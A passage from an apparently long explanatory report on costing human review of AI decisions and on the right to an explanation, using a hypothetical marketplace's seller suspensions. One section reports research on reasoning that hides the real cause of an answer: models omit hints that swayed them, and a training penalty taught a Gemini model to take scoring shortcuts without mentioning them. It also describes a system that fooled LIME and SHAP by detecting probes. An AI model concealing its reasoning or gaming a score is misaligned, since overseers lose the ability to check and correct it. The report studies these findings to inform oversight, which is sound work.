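Managers could instead put a price on harm to sellers and use the same break-even calculation as for refunds. If a clerk costs €400 a day and takes 24 minutes to review a suspension, each review costs €20. In the example of 1,000 flagged sellers, the AI proposes 900 suspensions, so reviewing them all costs €18,000. The reviews spare 12 honest sellers. The table leaves out the cost of the 44 rule-breakers whom the clerks mistakenly clear.

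| What the company counts | Value of sparing 12 sellers | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|
| Its own lost commission | €336 | €18,000 |
| The sellers' lost earnings | €15,120 | €18,000 |
| A two-point fall in life satisfaction for 14 days | About €14,000 | €18,000 |
| The same fall for three months | About €90,000 | €18,000 |

The last two rows use a method from the British Treasury, which values one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, at £13,000 per person per year in 2019 prices. The table converts this at €1.15 to the pound. The company shouldn't add these values to the lost earnings, because part of the fall in life satisfaction comes from losing the money.

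The method shows the harm to sellers, but it can't settle whether review is worthwhile here because the marketplace doesn't know how long that harm lasts. Review looks wasteful if sellers recover as soon as the suspension ends, but well worth its cost if they worry about money for three months. The marketplace could ask sellers it has wrongly suspended, though those who left the site may be hard to reach.

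Pricing harm by lost earnings also counts a seller who earns €30 a day for a third as much as one who earns €90, although the poorer seller may find the loss harder to bear. Valuing life satisfaction equally for everyone avoids this. Some people will still object to any price, because it lets a company treat someone's livelihood as a cost it may choose to impose. A company can partly meet that objection by using high estimates to justify reviewing more decisions, but never using low ones to remove a review that the law or its own rules require.

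The marketplace could also pay sellers €90 for each day of a wrongful suspension. A 14-day mistake would then cost the company €1,288 instead of €28, well above the €333 limit. The sellers' losses would appear in its accounts and in its managers' budgets. But the company would pay only for the mistakes it discovered, so it would need to make it easy for sellers to complain and have someone other than the suspension system's owner judge the complaints.

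## Requiring an explanation for each decision

A seller who wants to contest a suspension needs to know why it happened. If the marketplace mentions only "suspicious activity", an honest seller can't tell whether to send a receipt, a new photograph or proof of identity. One safeguard is a rule that AI may make decisions about people only if the company can explain each one. But "explain" has several meanings, and a company can follow the rule in one sense while telling the seller nothing useful.

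### Four explanations of one suspension

Suppose the seller deals only in genuine second-hand handbags. The marketplace's AI gives every seller a counterfeit risk score from 0 to 100 and suspends those who score above 50. The seller scores 90 because the old packaging in the photographs doesn't match the maker's current design and three buyers have complained this month.

| What it explains | What the marketplace could write | Who needs it most |
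|---|---|---|
| How the system works in general | "We score all sellers on their photographs, prices, complaints and sales history, and suspend those above 50." | The auditor |
| Which factors drove this case | "Your score was 90. The packaging in your photographs and three complaints raised it most." | The reviewer |
| What would have changed the result | "If the packaging had matched, your score would have been 40 and we would not have suspended you." | The seller |
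| Which policy justifies it | "We ban counterfeits. At high risk we suspend first, because a counterfeiter can sell dozens of bags while we investigate." | The seller and the auditor |

An auditor who examines thousands of suspensions needs to know what data the system uses, where the threshold is and how often the system is wrong. That description is the same for every seller, so it can't show a particular seller where the mistake in their case is. A clerk who reviews the case needs to know which factors affected the decision and what evidence supports them. A clerk who reads that the packaging raised the score can open the photographs and may remember that old packaging often misleads the AI. The seller needs to know what would have changed the result, because that shows what evidence is worth sending. Specialists call this a counterfactual explanation.

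People chose the policy, so no analysis of the AI can supply it. A manager set the threshold at 50 and decided to suspend whole accounts instead of hiding the suspect handbags, and a manager has to defend both choices.

Sometimes an accurate explanation shows that a decision is hard to defend. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish case in which a lender's system automatically refused a man a loan. He asked why and learned that he would have received it if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish. The explanation gave him grounds to object, even though he could hardly change his sex or first language to get the loan.

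Explanations can also be false. A faithful explanation states what actually produced the decision, not just a plausible reason for it. If the AI had based its decision on the seller's country, a clear and polite letter about packaging would lead the seller to gather proof of the box's age, which would not address the real reason.

### What the law requires

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision that significantly affects them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a description of the system or an explanation of the person's own case. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the right covers both the mechanism and the result.

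The dispute began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. An expert advising the Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, the value Dun & Bradstreet had assigned her for each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the result.

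The Court of Justice, however, held that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to say how far the result would have changed with different data. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the real assessment and the favourable score it sent CK. The words "actually applied" seem to make faithfulness a legal requirement, because a plausible account of some other calculation would not meet them.

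The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that relies on a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on how to apply the ruling. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) summarises the two levels of explanation they set out. Before any decision, an organisation should describe the process in general and the usual weight of each factor. On request, it should tell the person which of their data it used, how much each factor weighed in their case, any intermediate scores, and how these led to the result. The authority recommends a short overview first, with details a click away. It also wants plain language,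 and its example of a bad explanation tells an applicant that they scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1".

Under the draft, a trade secret or a risk that people will game the system can justify shortening an explanation but never omitting it. The organisation needs a concrete reason, and must tell the person that it has left something out and why. The marketplace could therefore keep secret which details of a label reveal a fake, but should still tell the seller that the packaging raised the score. The authority planned to publish the final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's conference notice *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

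Platforms use secrecy in disputes like the seller's. BarentsKrans, a Dutch law firm, describes a case in which X temporarily restricted a user's account in October 2023 after a critical post about an EU proposal. The user asked for the data behind the restriction, and X redacted much of its reply, citing business secrets and its employees' privacy. A district court ordered X to give the user full access or face a penalty, and X appealed.

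The GDPR generally gives an organisation a month to reply to a request for an explanation, so a 14-day suspension can end before the reply arrives. The Digital Services Act is more useful here because it requires platforms to give reasons no later than when they impose a restriction.

| Rule | When it applies | What the person receives |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated, significant decision | How the system used their data to reach the result |
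| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A platform removes content or restricts an account | The facts, the rule it relied on, and whether it used automation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision that relies on most kinds of listed high-risk AI | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit | The specific main reasons |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies even when a person takes the final decision, so an organisation can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer. The person affected must believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't apply where other EU law already grants the same right, and it probably doesn't cover the marketplace's suspensions, which aren't on the high-risk list. It isn't clear when people can first rely on it, because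 it is outside the chapter that the EU postponed to December 2027 but depends on that chapter to define which systems are high-risk. Its wording is also brief. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation should cover the system's purpose, the specific data used and how these led to the outcome, so that people can recognise a violation of their rights.

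The American credit rule dates from the 1970s and applies whether a banker or a computer decides. A lender that turns down an applicant must name the factors it actually scored, such as a short credit history, and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. It needn't explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant, so applicants learn which factors mattered but not how much each would have to change.

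### Readable models

A system is easiest to explain when people can read it. The Dutch draft gives the example of a formula for house prices in Groningen: €100,000 plus €5,000 for each square metre. The marketplace could give sellers 30 points for packaging that doesn't match and 10 for each complaint that month, and suspend those above 50. The handbag seller would have 60 points, and could work out without help that matching packaging would have kept the total below 50. This explanation is certain to be faithful because it is the calculation that produced the decision.

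A model becomes unreadable as it grows. A decision tree with eight branches fits on a page, but one with 3,000 does not, even if every branch is in plain words. Neural networks, including language models, combine so many values that nobody can follow the calculation directly.

### Explanations computed afterwards

For systems that people can't read, developers often calculate how much each factor contributed to a decision. One popular method, SHAP, uses an idea that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. SHAP adds the factors to a case in every possible order and averages the change in the score that each one causes.

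Suppose the handbag seller's score would be 20 with neither the packaging problem nor the complaints, 40 with either one alone, and 90 with both. Adding the packaging first raises the score by 20, and adding it second raises it by 50. Its Shapley value is the average:

½ × (40 − 20) + ½ × (90 − 40) = 35.

The complaints also get 35, so the two values account for the whole rise from 20 to 90. Proving the packaging genuine would lower the score to 40 and end the suspension. But a seller who subtracts 35 from 90 gets 55, which is still above the threshold, and might conclude that the proof wouldn't help. The attribution is a correct average, but it doesn't show whether proving the packaging genuine would end the suspension.

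Another method, LIME, makes many altered copies of a case, records how the score changes, and fits a simple model to the results. A dishonest company can exploit this. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) describes a system that decided real cases by race alone but ignored race when it detected altered copies. The explanations then often pointed to an irrelevant factor.

Counterfactuals avoid some of these problems. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them in 2017 as a way to explain a decision without revealing the model. The company changes one fact, runs the same system again and reports the result. However opaque the system is, the report is true of that change. But many such statements can be true at once. The handbag seller would also have avoided suspension if no buyers had complained. If the company reports only this, the seller may spend a week pleading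 with buyers instead of sending proof that the packaging is old.

The Dutch authority is cautious about all these methods. According to PPC Land, its draft cites a study that found none of them yet explains a decision completely enough for a person to check it. The authority considers no technique good enough for the most opaque models, and expects organisations to solve this problem before they use such a model. This is stricter than the position of the Court of Justice, which thought it might be enough to state what would have changed the result.

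### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should not need explanations computed after the decision. Such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell from the explanation which people those are.

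Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A model with three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well. Rudin argues that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. She therefore proposes that nobody use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A milder version would require developers to publish the accuracy of the best readable alternative.

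The argument about accuracy is most convincing for data that fit in a table, such as age and number of offences. It is weaker for photographs and free text, where simple rules about pixels or words usually perform badly. Rudin and others have developed image models that compare parts of a picture with known examples, but it is an open question whether these would match the best systems at spotting counterfeit handbags.

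The philosopher Alex John London raises a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that careful tests of an AI's accuracy matter more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it was effective. This comparison fits a diagnosis better than a suspension. A patient wants the treatment to work and can refuse it. The seller didn't choose the suspension and needs to show that this particular one is wrong, which is hard to do with only evidence that the AI is accurate on average.

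A company can partly follow Rudin by splitting the decision into two steps. An opaque AI looks at the photographs and reports findings, such as "packaging doesn't match", and a readable rule turns those findings into points. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a related technique by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into a short program and the program calculates the answer. That technique doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can write as a program. At the marketplace, nobody could explain why the AI reported that the packaging doesn't match, but the seller would know which finding to dispute and could use an old catalogue to do so.

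### A language model's account of its own reasoning

The Dutch draft rejects using a language model's own explanation of its decision, however fluent, to meet this requirement. If someone asks a model for the square root of 9 and then asks why it answered 3, it may reply that 3 times 3 is 9. That is a good reason to believe the answer, but it doesn't describe how the model found it.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text might seem more trustworthy because it comes first. Researchers test it by asking the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably influenced it, and a faithful account should mention the hint. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such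 cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models, including DeepSeek-R1, with 498 questions. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. That gap matters to a suspended seller, who would normally see only the final answer. The exact rates are uncertain because three automatic classification methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

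In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object to the hint test because a hint can shape a model's reasoning without being mentioned, so its omission doesn't prove that the written steps are invented. They tested small models, with three to eight billion parameters. For some of these, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test. This is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning as fiction, but the seller still can't contest a factor that the explanation leaves out.

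*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested language models on screening job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. It looked for factors that changed the models' decisions but appeared in less than 30% of their written reasoning. It found such factors in hiring by comparing decisions, and reading the explanations would not have revealed them.

Training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Language about shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%.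 The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, it took 126 at the end and left 46 unmentioned. The penalty is the likely cause, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where it couldn't affect the reasoning. Google examined one small run outside any product, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The company cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

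A business could easily make the same mistake. Suppose auditors find that the marketplace's AI sometimes cites a seller's country as a reason for suspension, and engineers retrain it not to give that reason. The AI may keep using the country but stop mentioning it, and the auditors would no longer see the problem. The engineers should instead test whether the decisions still change when only the seller's country is changed.

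The same test can check any explanation. If the AI names the packaging as its main reason, staff can run the case again with packaging that matches. If the result changes, that supports the explanation. If it stays the same, the explanation may be false, although the complaints alone might have been enough to produce that result.

People can't reliably explain their own decisions either. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the right. They said they chose it for the quality of its fabric, and none mentioned its position. A clerk who suspends sellers may be just as mistaken about why. It would be unfair to require faithful explanations only from the AI, but the company can run the AI's case again a thousand times with one fact changed, which it can't do with the clerk.

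### Whether explanations help reviewers

A clerk who reads the AI's reasons might notice a weak one, or might find the proposal more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested this with people who judged the tone of reviews or answered questions from a law school entrance test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

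Readable models have a similar problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the model's simple formula understood the model better. But when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, they were less likely to correct it than people who couldn't see the formula, perhaps because the numbers distracted them. Rudin's argument for readable models is therefore stronger for the seller, who has one case and a good reason to study it, than for a clerk who has a hundred.

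Extra reasoning can mislead an automated reviewer too. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's actions. The model missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it was also given the full written reasoning. OpenAI hasn't said how many records this involved or why the model did worse, and other tests found that written reasoning helped reveal problems. The result still supports the design of Claude Code's automated check, which doesn't read the agent's explanations.

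*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) accounts for these mixed results convincingly by arguing that an explanation helps a reviewer only if it makes the answer easier to verify. The law students who reviewed default judgments had quotations from the case file, which they could check in seconds. At the marketplace, a clerk who is told only that "the packaging looks counterfeit" has to trust the AI, but can see the mistake when shown the seller's photograph beside pictures of the maker's packaging from the same year.

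### Accuracy, audits and the right to contest

If a company replaces an accurate system with a less accurate one that is easier to understand, its mistakes may harm more honest people, but a good explanation can shorten the harm. In the earlier example, the AI wrongly suspends 20 of every 1,000 sellers it flags. Suppose an easier-to-understand system wrongly suspends 26. A wrongly suspended seller loses €270 if a complaint succeeds within three days and €1,260 otherwise. The table assumes that clear reasons double the share of honest sellers who succeed within three days, from 25% to 50%.

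| System | Honest sellers suspended | Reinstated after three days | Sellers' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, with vague reasons | 20 | 5 | €20,250 |
| Readable | 26 | 13 | €19,890 |
| Opaque, with tested counterfactuals | 20 | 10 | €15,300 |

The readable system does slightly less harm here despite making more mistakes. If it wrongfully suspended 27 sellers instead of 26, it would do slightly more harm. The option in the last row is the best, but only if counterfactuals help sellers as much as a readable rule does, and a counterfactual about packaging may leave out something else that mattered. The marketplace should therefore first find out how much accuracy it would lose with a readable system. If Rudin is right about the marketplace's kind of data, it may lose none.

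Some critics of explanations would rather audit outcomes. Auditors could find that second-hand dealers are a tenth of the sellers but receive most of the wrongful suspensions. No single suspension letter would reveal this, because each one gives a sensible reason about packaging. Auditors can also check a system whose workings nobody understands, and a company can't pass an audit just by writing fluent explanations. But audits mainly protect future sellers, and next month's statistics won't help the handbag seller who was suspended today.

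A right to contest helps that seller directly, provided that a person reviews the evidence afresh. The right still depends on some explanation because, as the Court of Justice reasoned in the Dun & Bradstreet case, people can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. They don't need to understand the whole system. The handbag seller needs to know that the packaging was decisive, which rule it appeared to break and where to send the proof.

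The marketplace could therefore require different explanations for different classes of decision. When it refuses a €30 refund because the courier recorded a delivery, the delivery record and the rule are enough. For a suspension, the notice should include the factors, a tested counterfactual and the policy, while the general description should be kept for auditors. If staff can't produce a counterfactual that holds when they run the case again, the AI should only flag the seller, and a clerk should decide on evidence that the seller can see.

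Managers can also test whether their explanations work. They could randomly send suspended sellers one of two versions of the notice, both meeting the legal minimum. Experienced staff would then thoroughly re-examine every suspension to find the honest sellers. To detect a rise in successful complaints from 25% to 50%, managers would need about 110 wrongly suspended sellers. At 40 suspensions a day, of which about 2% are wrong, that would take roughly four months. If sellers rate one notice as clearer but it doesn't help more of the honest ones win, it has only made the decision more persuasive.

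## What these rules cost and who bears the cost

Preparing and testing an explanation for each suspended seller takes staff time, as do reviews and audits. Part of this burden appears in the company's accounts as wages. The rest falls on buyers who wait, sellers who lose income and sometimes the clerks.

### Four policies for the marketplace

The marketplace's managers could have clerks review everything. They could set only a money limit, so that clerks review refunds and payments above €333, the break-even amount for a clerk who catches 60% of mistakes. They could keep that limit and have a person decide every suspension. Or they could do both and also require a tested explanation for each suspended seller and a daily audit of 150 refunds.

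The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- The AI gets 2% of refunds, supplier payments and suspensions wrong. Clerks catch 60% of these mistakes and never overturn a correct refund or payment.
- Each day, 200 refunds exceed €333 and average €500. All 200 supplier payments exceed the limit and average €8,000.
- It costs €4 to review or audit a refund or payment, €20 to review a suspension, and €10 to prepare and test an explanation.
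- Cases arrive evenly day and night. Just enough clerks work the same eight hours every day to clear them in order of arrival.
- A quarter of wrongly suspended sellers win a complaint within three days if the reasons are vague, and half do if the reasons are clear. The others stay suspended for 14 days, and the table counts only these as left standing.

| Policy | Reviews per day | Staff cost per day | Company loss prevented per day | Average wait for a €30 refund | Wrongful suspensions left standing per 30 days |
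|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 20,240 | €81,600 | €26,400 | 8 hours | 7 |
| Money limit only | 400 | €1,600 | €20,400 | Seconds | 18 |
| Money limit and human decision on suspensions | 440 | €2,400 | €20,400 | Seconds | 7 |
| The same with explanations and audits | 440, plus 150 audits | €3,400 | €20,400, plus any gain from repairs | Seconds | 5 |

Reviewing everything costs €80,000 a day more than applying the money limit and prevents only another €6,000 of losses. That €80,000 is the pay of 200 clerks, so the company's savings from choosing a limit are mostly those clerks' wages.

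Using the money limit alone is the cheapest policy, but it leaves the largest number of honest sellers suspended. It would also normally be unlawful in the EU.

Mistakes in the small refunds cost €10,000 a day, and the audits cost €600 a day. The audits don't prevent losses by themselves, but they pay for themselves if engineers use the findings to remove 6% of those losses.

### How the catch rate changes the ranking

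In the company's own accounts, the money limit is the cheapest policy at every catch rate, because the stricter policies mainly prevent losses to sellers. To compare the policies fairly, the managers have to put a price on those losses. The next table uses the high estimate of €7,500 for each wrongful suspension left standing, the value of a two-point fall in life satisfaction for three months. It adds each policy's staff cost above that of the money limit, and leaves out losses on refunds and payments because all three policies prevent the same amount.

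| Policy | Cost per 30 days if clerks catch 13.6% | If they catch 60% | If they catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money limit only | €135,000 | €135,000 | €135,000 |
| Money limit and human decision on suspensions | €140,600 | €78,000 | €37,500 |
| The same with explanations and audits | €131,800 | €90,000 | €63,000 |

At a catch rate of 60%, having a human decide suspensions is clearly worth the cost. At 13.6%, the testers' rate in Anthropic's study, clerks spare so few sellers that their review costs more than it saves. The two policies cost the same at about 18%.

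Explanations become more valuable as clerks get worse, because they help the sellers the clerks have failed. If clerks catch only 13.6%, the marketplace could do better still by explaining every suspension and leaving none for clerks to decide, at a cost of about €102,000. EU law would normally prohibit this.

Reviewing everything ranks last at any catch rate. Even clerks who never missed a mistake would cost €79,200 a day to prevent €10,000 of losses on small refunds. In practice, clerks who reviewed everything would probably catch a smaller share of mistakes, because almost every case they saw would be harmless. If their catch rate fell to 13.6%, reviewing everything would prevent about €6,000 of losses a day, less than a third of what the money limit prevents with attentive clerks.

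The ranking also depends on the €7,500 figure. If the managers count only lost earnings, the money limit ranks first at any realistic catch rate. The table leaves out rule-breakers whom clerks clear by mistake. If clerks clear 5% of rule-breakers, about 59 return to the site each month, which strengthens the case against review by inattentive clerks.

### Making each review cheaper

A company can also lower the cost of review by showing reviewers where to look. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the benefits themselves. Many states therefore want experienced staff to check cases before any money goes out.

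The simulation used cases that government auditors had already examined. In one method, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and reviewers search the riskiest for errors. In another, an AI flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In the combined method, reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

Twenty-seven states and other jurisdictions started at or above the 6% threshold. The combined method brought 26 of them below it, the risk ranking 25 and the AI flags alone 19. The flags did worst because an AI that reads the file can't detect income the applicant never mentioned. Where both the ranking and the combined method succeeded, the ranking typically cost about seven times as much.

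Much of that gap comes from the assumptions. A reviewer is assumed to take ten minutes to search one part of a case and to find an existing error half the time. Checking a flag is assumed to take five minutes, with 80% of flags pointing to real errors and the reviewer correcting 80% of those. At the assumed $40 an hour, each error corrected through a flag costs about $5. If one in ten of the parts searched contains an error, each error corrected by searching costs about $133. When Chohlas-Wood assumed that searches succeed 80% or 90% of the time, the overall cost ratio fell to 2.8 or 2.5, respectively.

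The calculation leaves out the cost of building the system, and nobody has yet established that AI can flag SNAP errors this reliably. People also make the final decision under all three methods, so the result doesn't support letting AI decide alone. It does suggest that precise flags could help the marketplace get more from its clerks. If such flags halved the cost of a review to €2 and raised the catch rate to 80%, the break-even limit would fall from €333 to €125, and clerks could review many more of the smaller claims.

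Cheaper reviews may only buy time if the number of cases keeps growing. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, considers institutions that must review whatever the public submits, such as patent offices. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by

ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years.

Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Refund claims could rise similarly once buyers' AI agents file them, but buyers can't claim refunds on more purchases than they make.

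### What delay costs

Approving each of an AI's actions takes up programmers' time. Anthropic reports that business users who replaced these approvals with its automated check shipped about 25% more code changes. If skipping approvals accounts for the whole difference, approving each action reduces output by a fifth. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and the busiest programmers may also be the most likely to switch.

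People also find ways around a rule that takes too much of their time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests bypassed. A company that requires approval for everything may therefore get less real review than one that requires it only for serious actions.

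Delay itself harms people waiting for a benefit, because a family can't recover the meals it missed while an office checked its application. Chohlas-Wood warns that review before payment could slow approvals or lead to burdensome requests for documents, and the simulation measures neither. The official error rate counts the money a state paid wrongly, but not the days people waited. A state judged by that rate has reason to add checks, because applicants bear the delay.

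The marketplace can decide in advance who is worse off when a clerk's review is late. If no clerk has decided a refund within 24 hours, the system could pay it, up to the usual spending caps. If no clerk has examined a proposed suspension, the account could stay open, while the AI hides any listing that looks dangerous. If missed deadlines favour buyers and sellers, managers also have a reason to employ enough clerks.

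### What a regulator could and couldn't price

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) is a draft assessment of what the regulator's new guidance would cost and achieve. The only cost to organisations that it estimates is the time spent reading the guidance. A manager takes 3 hours and 10 minutes to read the 14,184 words, which costs £111. The ICO estimates that 44,000 British businesses use automated decisions, so one reading in each would cost £4.9 million in total. The ICO calls the £111 a lower bound because several teams in a large company will have to read the guidance.

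The assessment gives no figure for the cost of testing systems for fairness, keeping records or answering people's objections. The ICO attributes these costs mostly to the law itself. The assessment lists a saving of about £4.7 million a year on legal advice among the benefits, but a footnote attributes this to the 2025 Act, not the guidance. The assessment also puts no monetary value on the harm that the guidance might prevent. Its conclusion that the benefits outweigh the costs is therefore a judgement, though a reasonable one because the measured cost is so small.

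The ICO says that when automated decisions go wrong, individuals often bear the consequences, such as delay, stress and unfair outcomes, while the organisation that uses the system does not. Economists call this a negative externality, and the suspended seller's lost income is an example.

### The incentive to add a token human

The strictest data protection rules on automated decisions apply only if no person had a meaningful part in the decision. A company can avoid them by adding a person, and the cheapest way to do that is to have someone approve decisions without looking at them. If a clerk spends 30 seconds on each of the 40 daily suspensions, the work costs €17 a day instead of €800, which saves the company about €286,000 a year.

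The seller may then be worse off than if the company had openly automated the decision. In the UK, a company that treats the clerk's click as meaningful human involvement will not offer the safeguards the law requires for automated suspensions, such as the right to contest them.

Official statistics can't show how common this is. In 2024 only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported making automated decisions. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" and infers that people are still involved in many of the decisions. There is reason to doubt this, because the ICO's own report on recruitment found that many employers were mistaken about it. In another survey cited in the assessment, 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% said they do so significantly. These figures are self-reported and don't measure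 how many errors the checks find.

In its October 2026 call for evidence on AI agents, the ICO said approval thresholds should match the risk. According to Legal 500, human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions may not count as meaningful involvement. The ICO wants people involved at "critical moments" and wants logs detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) adds that the rules on automated decisions can apply even when an outcome results from both automated and human decisions.

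For the marketplace, this position supports making a real human decision on each suspension and only lightly controlling harmless steps, such as looking up a delivery record. It is not yet formal guidance. The call closed on 20 November, and Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, expects the ICO to publish guidance in spring 2027. Lawyers read EU law similarly. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* says routine approval of a system's recommendations is unlikely to be enough.

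A stricter definition of human involvement doesn't remove the incentive to add a token clerk, because regulators seldom watch clerks at work. One remedy is to base duties on a decision's effect instead of on the absence of a human, so that a company gains nothing by adding one. Canada's impact levels and the AI Act's right to an explanation both work this way.

Another remedy is to ask for evidence that the review works, such as the share of planted errors that clerks correct. Too little time spent on each case is also a warning sign. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours for each application after they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

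### Who takes the blame

A clerk who approves a decision may later have to answer for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

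A fatal accident in 2018 shows how responsibility can be divided. A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The driver employed to watch the car was looking away from the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its test drivers poorly. The driver was at fault, but a company that has someone watch a usually reliable machine for hours should expect that person's attention to lapse.

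At the marketplace, a clerk with 100 cases a day did not choose the AI or the pace. ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* points out that organisations can't fully control an agent's behaviour but do control whether to use it and how much risk to accept. That is a good reason to hold managers responsible for the system, the workload and the information on the clerk's screen. A clerk who had time to read clear evidence but ignored it should still be held responsible, because someone who can never be blamed has less reason to check.

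*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends two measures that would make this division fairer. An organisation should set a maximum workload for each reviewer, and slow the system, pause less important agents or add reviewers when the work exceeds it. Reviewers should also have the authority to stop an agent and reverse its actions. A reviewer without that authority can approve a harmful process but can't end it.

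### Small claims and access to a person

Under a €333 limit, a clerk reviews a refund claim for a €500 coat but not one for a €25 kettle, even if the kettle's buyer needs the money more. Each day, 19,800 refund claims fall below the limit. If half of the AI's mistakes on these are wrongful refusals, 198 buyers a day lose about €25 each, and no clerk sees their cases. The break-even formula can't correct this because it leaves out how much the money matters to the buyer.

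If the AI proposes 1,000 refusals a day, having clerks check them all costs €4,000 a day, more than the whole staff cost of the policy with explanations and audits. Letting refused buyers ask for a clerk's review would be cheaper. If a fifth of them did, the reviews would cost €800 a day.

Buyers who contest a refusal are more likely to know that they can, to write confidently and to have the time, so they are not necessarily the ones the AI has treated worst. Clerks should therefore also review a random sample of refusals that nobody contested. Reviewing fifty a day would cost €200 and show how many wrongly refused buyers give up.

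Some organisations may be tempted to ration their staff's attention by price. Naito proposes imposing waits or other burdens on heavy users of reviewers' time, and accepts that wealthy applicants can pay to avoid them. This may be tolerable among companies that file patents. But a marketplace that sold access to a clerk would best protect the customers who could most easily absorb the AI's mistakes.

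### Losing the skill to review

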